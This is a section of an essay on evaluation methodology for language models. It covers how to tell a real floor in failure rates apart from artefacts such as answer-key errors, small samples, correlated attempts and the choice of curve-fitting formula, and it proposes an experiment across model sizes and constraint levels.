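Few experiments vary both the model and the constraint, and fewer still use several sizes from one family. The largest model in the Gemma 2 study has 27 billion parameters, and the largest in the SQL study has 7 billion. Companies mostly don't disclose the sizes of their commercial models, so Wang and colleagues had to leave the Claude, GPT and Gemini models out of their comparison by size. Researchers can compare these models only by how strong they are.

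A model's strength also depends on the test. In Jiang and colleagues' study of unusable replies, Claude Opus 5, a leading model, failed most often and gained the most percentage points from written requirements. On ContractBench, GPT-5.1 did far worse than GPT-5, although both came from the same pretrained model.

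## How can a real plateau be measured?

To show that a failure rate has really stopped falling, researchers need a test with almost no errors in its answer key, thousands of separate tasks, and at least one large model that they leave out when they fit a curve. Without these, the rate can appear to level off because of errors in the answer key, chance, or the choice of formula.

### Plateaus that come from the test

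Errors in an answer key create a minimum measured failure rate that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 percent of the questions, and every model counts as failing on them. If the true failure rate on the other questions falls from 8 percent to 4, 2 and 1, the measured rate falls from 12.6 percent to 8.8, 6.9 and 6.0. Each step halves the true failure rate, but the measured reductions shrink from 30 percent to 22 and then 14.

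Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One of the removed questions begins with ten cow stalls and ends with twenty. The table gives the share of flawed questions in four of the benchmarks and the average failure rate of the models before and after cleaning:

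| Benchmark | Flawed questions | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 10% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 9% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 36% | 22.5% | 6.0% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 2.5% | 8.3% | 7.7% |

In 8 of the 14 benchmarks that allowed this comparison, flawed questions caused more than half of the recorded errors. But it is hard to guess how many errors flawed questions cause from their number alone. On GSM8K, 9 percent of the questions were flawed, yet models failed only 3.4 percent of all questions, so the models must often have matched wrong answers in the answer key. Subtracting the share of flawed questions from the failure rate would therefore overcorrect.

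Cleaning also revealed differences that the noise had hidden. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on an average of 1.9 percent of the cleaned questions, compared with 4.0 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Some of the remaining failures were systematic, though they could have been dismissed as noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20 percent of the time.

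A test can also be too easy to show progress. On SingleOp, a set of 150 one-step arithmetic problems, 19 of the 24 models made no errors after the cleaning. GPT-4o mini and the much stronger o1 both had perfect scores, so the test can't show which of them fails less often.

Choosing questions because models fail them inflates the measured failure rate. Suppose a model always fails 10 prompts out of 1,000, fails another 90 a tenth of the time, and never fails the rest. Its overall failure rate is 1.9 percent. If researchers try each prompt four times and keep those with at least one failure, they will keep about 41 prompts, and the model will fail 32 percent of new attempts at them. If they calculate the rate from the original attempts instead, it rises to 46 percent. Kelly and colleagues selected their seed prompts in a similar way.

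This kind of selection distorts trends too. If researchers pick prompts that this year's models fail, next year's models will probably do better on them even if their overall failure rate is the same, because some of their failures will be on different prompts. If researchers instead write a new test for each generation, the failure rate can stay high for years while models improve. Something similar happens with benchmarks in general. Vendrow and colleagues describe how developers replace a benchmark with a harder one once scores reach about 90 to 95 percent, so nobody has a reason to fix the remaining failures.

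### What bunched scores reveal

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, devised an index for detecting when a benchmark no longer separates the best models, and applied it to 60 text benchmarks. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference, the typical size of chance variation in it. If the scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 if they differ by one standard error and to 0.02 if they differ by two. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues consider high.

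A high index shows that the top scores are close together, but not why. Akhtar and colleagues use "saturation" only for scores bunched near the highest possible score, and call bunching at a lower level "stagnation". The index doesn't distinguish between them, because it uses the best score so far as the maximum. For example, if two benchmarks have 10,000 questions each, top scores of 92 and 90 percent on the first give an index of 0.78, and top scores of 42 and 40 percent on the second give 0.92. The second therefore looks more saturated, even though its best model fails 58 percent of the questions.

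Majumdar used the saturation index to look for reliability ceilings. But top scores can also bunch together because the test is small, because all current training methods share a weakness, or because the scoring is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite an example of faulty scoring from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models failed most often had tests that rejected working solutions.

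The count of 29 also depends on an unusual choice. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root when they calculate the standard error, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. A benchmark with 10,000 questions is treated as if it had 100. With all 10,000, the index for scores of 92 and 90 percent would be almost zero. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18 percent stayed in the same one of five categories.

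Even a large test may not separate neighbouring models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed the MMLU scores of nine models on 14,042 questions. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. One was the gap of 0.8 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that gap is real, the second model has about 7 percent fewer failures, so a result that is not significant is not evidence that progress has stopped. (Chandrahas had only the total scores. A comparison question by question might have found more differences.)

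### Counting rare failures

A test with no failures can only set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure show that the rate is probably below 1 percent, and 3,000 show that it is probably below 0.1 percent. Showing that a system meets the strict end of the SIL 4 band, 1 in 100,000, would take about 300,000 trials without a dangerous failure.

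Comparing two systems takes more trials. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each system is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With the constant 7.85, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials for each system |
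|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 |

Once failures are rare, detecting each further halving of the failure rate takes about twice as many trials as the last, because the experimenter needs roughly the same number of failures every time, about 47 from the worse system and half as many from the better one. If the number of trials stays fixed, even a halving will eventually go undetected, and progress will seem to have stopped.

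Testing both systems on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to tell their failure rates apart. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and comparing results task by task removes that shared variation. In the most favourable case, the better system fails only on tasks that the worse one also fails. Distinguishing a 1 percent failure rate from a 0.5 percent rate then takes about 1,600 tasks instead of 4,700.

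### Why repeated attempts are not new evidence

These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated attempts at the same prompt are not independent. Suppose a researcher runs 100 prompts 47 times each, for a total of 4,700 attempts, and the model fails one prompt every time and the others never. The measured failure rate is 1 percent. If all the attempts were independent, its standard error would be 0.145 percentage points. Because only the 100 prompts are independent, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, roughly seven times as large. Another random set of 100 prompts could easily include no prompts that the model always fails, or three of them.

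The remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results in the same group, such as all the attempts at one prompt or all the questions about one text. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 texts, the clustered error was about three times as large as the ordinary one. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each given in ten languages, it was almost twice as large.

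Repeated attempts still have some value. If n tasks get K attempts each, the variance of the measured failure rate (the square of its standard error) is:

variance = (B + W/K) / n

B is the variation between tasks and W is the variation between attempts at the same task. More attempts reduce only W. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across tasks, a second attempt cuts the variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, but more tasks can bring it as close to zero as needed.

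Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove W, because this can change the failure rate itself. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly across questions from one third to 100 percent. It fails a third of the questions on average. At temperature zero, the same model always gives its more likely answer and fails only a quarter.

NIST's *New Report* describes a February 2026 publication in which the US standards agency separates two measures that are often confused in a single score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. A claim about a floor concerns generalized accuracy, so its margin of error has to account for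 chance in which questions were on the test.

NIST recommends a statistical model called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. It can also separate inconsistency in answers to the same question from differences between questions. The tested models averaged about 83 percent on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the fallacy task, but results varied more between questions.

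### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict them. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a particular bad output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas, even if that output never appeared in testing. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

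For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that the exponent will keep falling by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

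For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 percent of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to estimate the risk with 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72 percent were, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

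The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, but attackers may not. It also forecasts how one model will behave with more prompts, not how a larger model would behave. Still, these probabilities of failing could help in the search for a floor, because they might distinguish two models that both have no failures in a test.

### Fitting a curve with and without a floor

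With enough reliable measurements, researchers can fit a formula and see whether it needs a floor. Suppose they have models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 64 billion parameters, and first measure only the four smaller ones. In this invented example, N is the number of parameters in billions, and the two formulas give the failure rate in percent:

without a floor: 12 / N^0.33

with a floor of 3 percent: 3 + 9 / N^0.5

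| Parameters | Measured | Without a floor | With a 3 percent floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 billion | 9.4% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 billion | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| 8 billion | 6.1% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| 64 billion | held out | 3.0% | 4.1% |

Both formulas come within 0.2 points of all four measurements. Even with 5,000 tasks per model, the margins of error are 0.7 to 0.9 points, so these measurements are too imprecise to show which formula is better. Testing the largest model on 5,000 tasks can settle this, because its failure rate would have a margin of error of about half a point, which is enough to tell 3.0 percent from 4.1.

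If the largest model fails 3.0 percent of the time, that is strong evidence against a floor of 3 percent, but not against a lower one. The formula 1 + 11 / N^0.38, which has a floor of 1 percent, fits the four smaller models about as well and predicts 3.3 percent for the largest. Distinguishing 3.3 percent from 3.0 percent would take almost 50,000 tasks.

Tests of this kind have given different results. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) fitted a formula without a floor to models of 7.6 to 130 million parameters that solve problems by generating a series of images. The formula predicted the error per step of a 458-million-parameter model to within 2 percent on one group of tasks and 8 percent on another. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) found that a formula with a floor predicted held-out results better for models that match images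 to text. Both findings can be right because the studies cover different tasks and scales.

Holding out a model matters because a close fit is a poor guide to accurate prediction. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) shows that the exponent that best fits the available data can differ considerably from the one that best predicts larger scales. Including a floor also changes the rest of the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models, an open family trained on the same data, and found that including a floor changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two.

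The floor is usually the least certain number. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted the same formula to separate samples of training runs at four sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors differed greatly. Mlodozeniec and Frei give an invented example of two curves that fit almost equally well but imply a 75-fold difference in the compute needed to reach a given loss. They developed an algorithm that finds the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits, which is more honest to report than a single curve.

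A fitted floor can appear when the true floor is zero. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, simulated error curves with no floor and fitted the standard formula to them. The fitted floor made up between 1 and 98 percent of the remaining error, depending on the shape of the curve. Across 117 published curves relating error to resources such as model size or computing power, the median share was 96 percent. One of the simulated curves also gave 96 percent, so the published floors may reflect the shape of the curves more than any limit.

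Software engineers face a similar problem when they use the bugs found so far to predict how many remain. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) examines formulas for the total number of failures found over time. An inflection point in such a curve is where the rate of failures stops rising and starts to fall. Huynh fitted curves to 1,000 simulated histories whose true shape was known, and 355 of the fitted curves had the wrong number of inflection points. The simulations were deliberately close to borderline cases, so errors should be less common in ordinary data.

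Huynh also tested a method that is supposed to report how many inflection points the data support. In one group of 200 histories, it gave a single number only 22 times, and 11 of those were wrong.

An IBM project recorded 46 failures in 21 days. Huynh fitted a curve to the first 14 days, and it gets steeper throughout that period. When the curve is extended to day 21, it starts to level off halfway through day 15. No data from after day 14 went into the fit, so the slowdown comes from the formula. Similarly, a floor far below every measured failure rate may come from the choice of formula.

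### A complete experiment

An experiment that could detect a floor, and show whether size and constraints remove the same failures, would need at least five sizes of one model family. Each size would face the same tasks under four levels of constraint:

| Level | The model receives | Software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short task description | Nothing |
| 2 | Full written requirements | Nothing |
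| 3 | Full written requirements | The output format |
| 4 | Full written requirements | The format and checks on the content |

The models should differ widely in size, such as 0.5, 2, 8, 32 and 128 billion parameters, and should all have the same training data and post-training. Otherwise a change in training method could look like a plateau, as may have happened with the largest Qwen3 model. Training several copies of the smaller models would show how much results vary by chance. Pythia has enough sizes, but its models date from 2023 and are too weak to follow a detailed specification, so a developer would probably have to train a new family.

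Researchers should use new tasks that no model has seen in training, and draw them at random from a defined kind of work without looking at which ones models fail. Several people should answer each task independently, since disagreement may mean the task is ambiguous. The researchers should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct, because rechecking only the failures can lower the measured failure rate but never raise it. The answer key's final error rate must be well below any floor they hope to find, because a key with errors in 1 percent of tasks can't establish a floor of 1 percent.

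With 5,000 tasks and four attempts at each, the experiment would take 400,000 attempts. The content checks at level 4 must be separate from the answer key, or they would catch every wrong answer by design. At that level, software should reject a bad answer without asking for another, because otherwise some of the gain would come from the extra attempt. The four attempts already show what a retry would achieve.

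For every combination of size and constraint, the researchers would report:

- the share of single attempts that give a wrong answer, and separately the share with no accepted answer
- the share of tasks that fail in all four attempts, and the share that fail in at least one
- the share of correct answers that the constraint blocks or spoils
- the cost per task

Researchers should report each constraint's benefit in percentage points and as a proportion of the failures that occur without it, since only the proportions can show whether size and constraints are substitutes. If the largest model gave wrong answers 4 percent of the time without the content checks, the researchers would have to tell whether the checks cut that rate by half, to 2 percent, or only by a quarter, to 3 percent. Telling these apart takes about 3,800 tasks, so 5,000 would be enough.

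The kind of mixed model NIST recommends could estimate all these effects together while treating attempts at the same task as related. The usual version compares odds, which are close to proportions only when failures are rare, so the researchers should also calculate the proportions directly.

To look for a floor, researchers would fit curves with and without one to the results from the four smaller model sizes, separately at each constraint level, and publish the predictions before testing the largest model. The results would support a floor if the largest model's failure rate was clearly above the prediction without a floor and close to the prediction with one. The evidence would be stronger if all the nearly optimal fits had a floor above zero, and if the two largest models failed the same tasks in every attempt and a new check of the answer key found no errors for those tasks. Even then,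 the floor would apply only to that way of building and training models.

A proposed floor is easier to disprove than to confirm, because one model with a failure rate clearly below it is enough to disprove it. No experiment can rule out every floor, but the upper limit on a model's failure rate is also an upper limit on the floor. If the largest model made no errors on 5,000 independent tasks, any floor would probably be below 0.06 percent.

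The four constraint levels have no natural scale, so a curve fitted through them would mean little. To look for a limit to what constraints can achieve, the researchers would have to read the wrong answers that pass at level 4 and sort them by cause. A better check could catch answers that break a written rule, but if a wrong answer breaks no rule, the specification is incomplete and enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not help.
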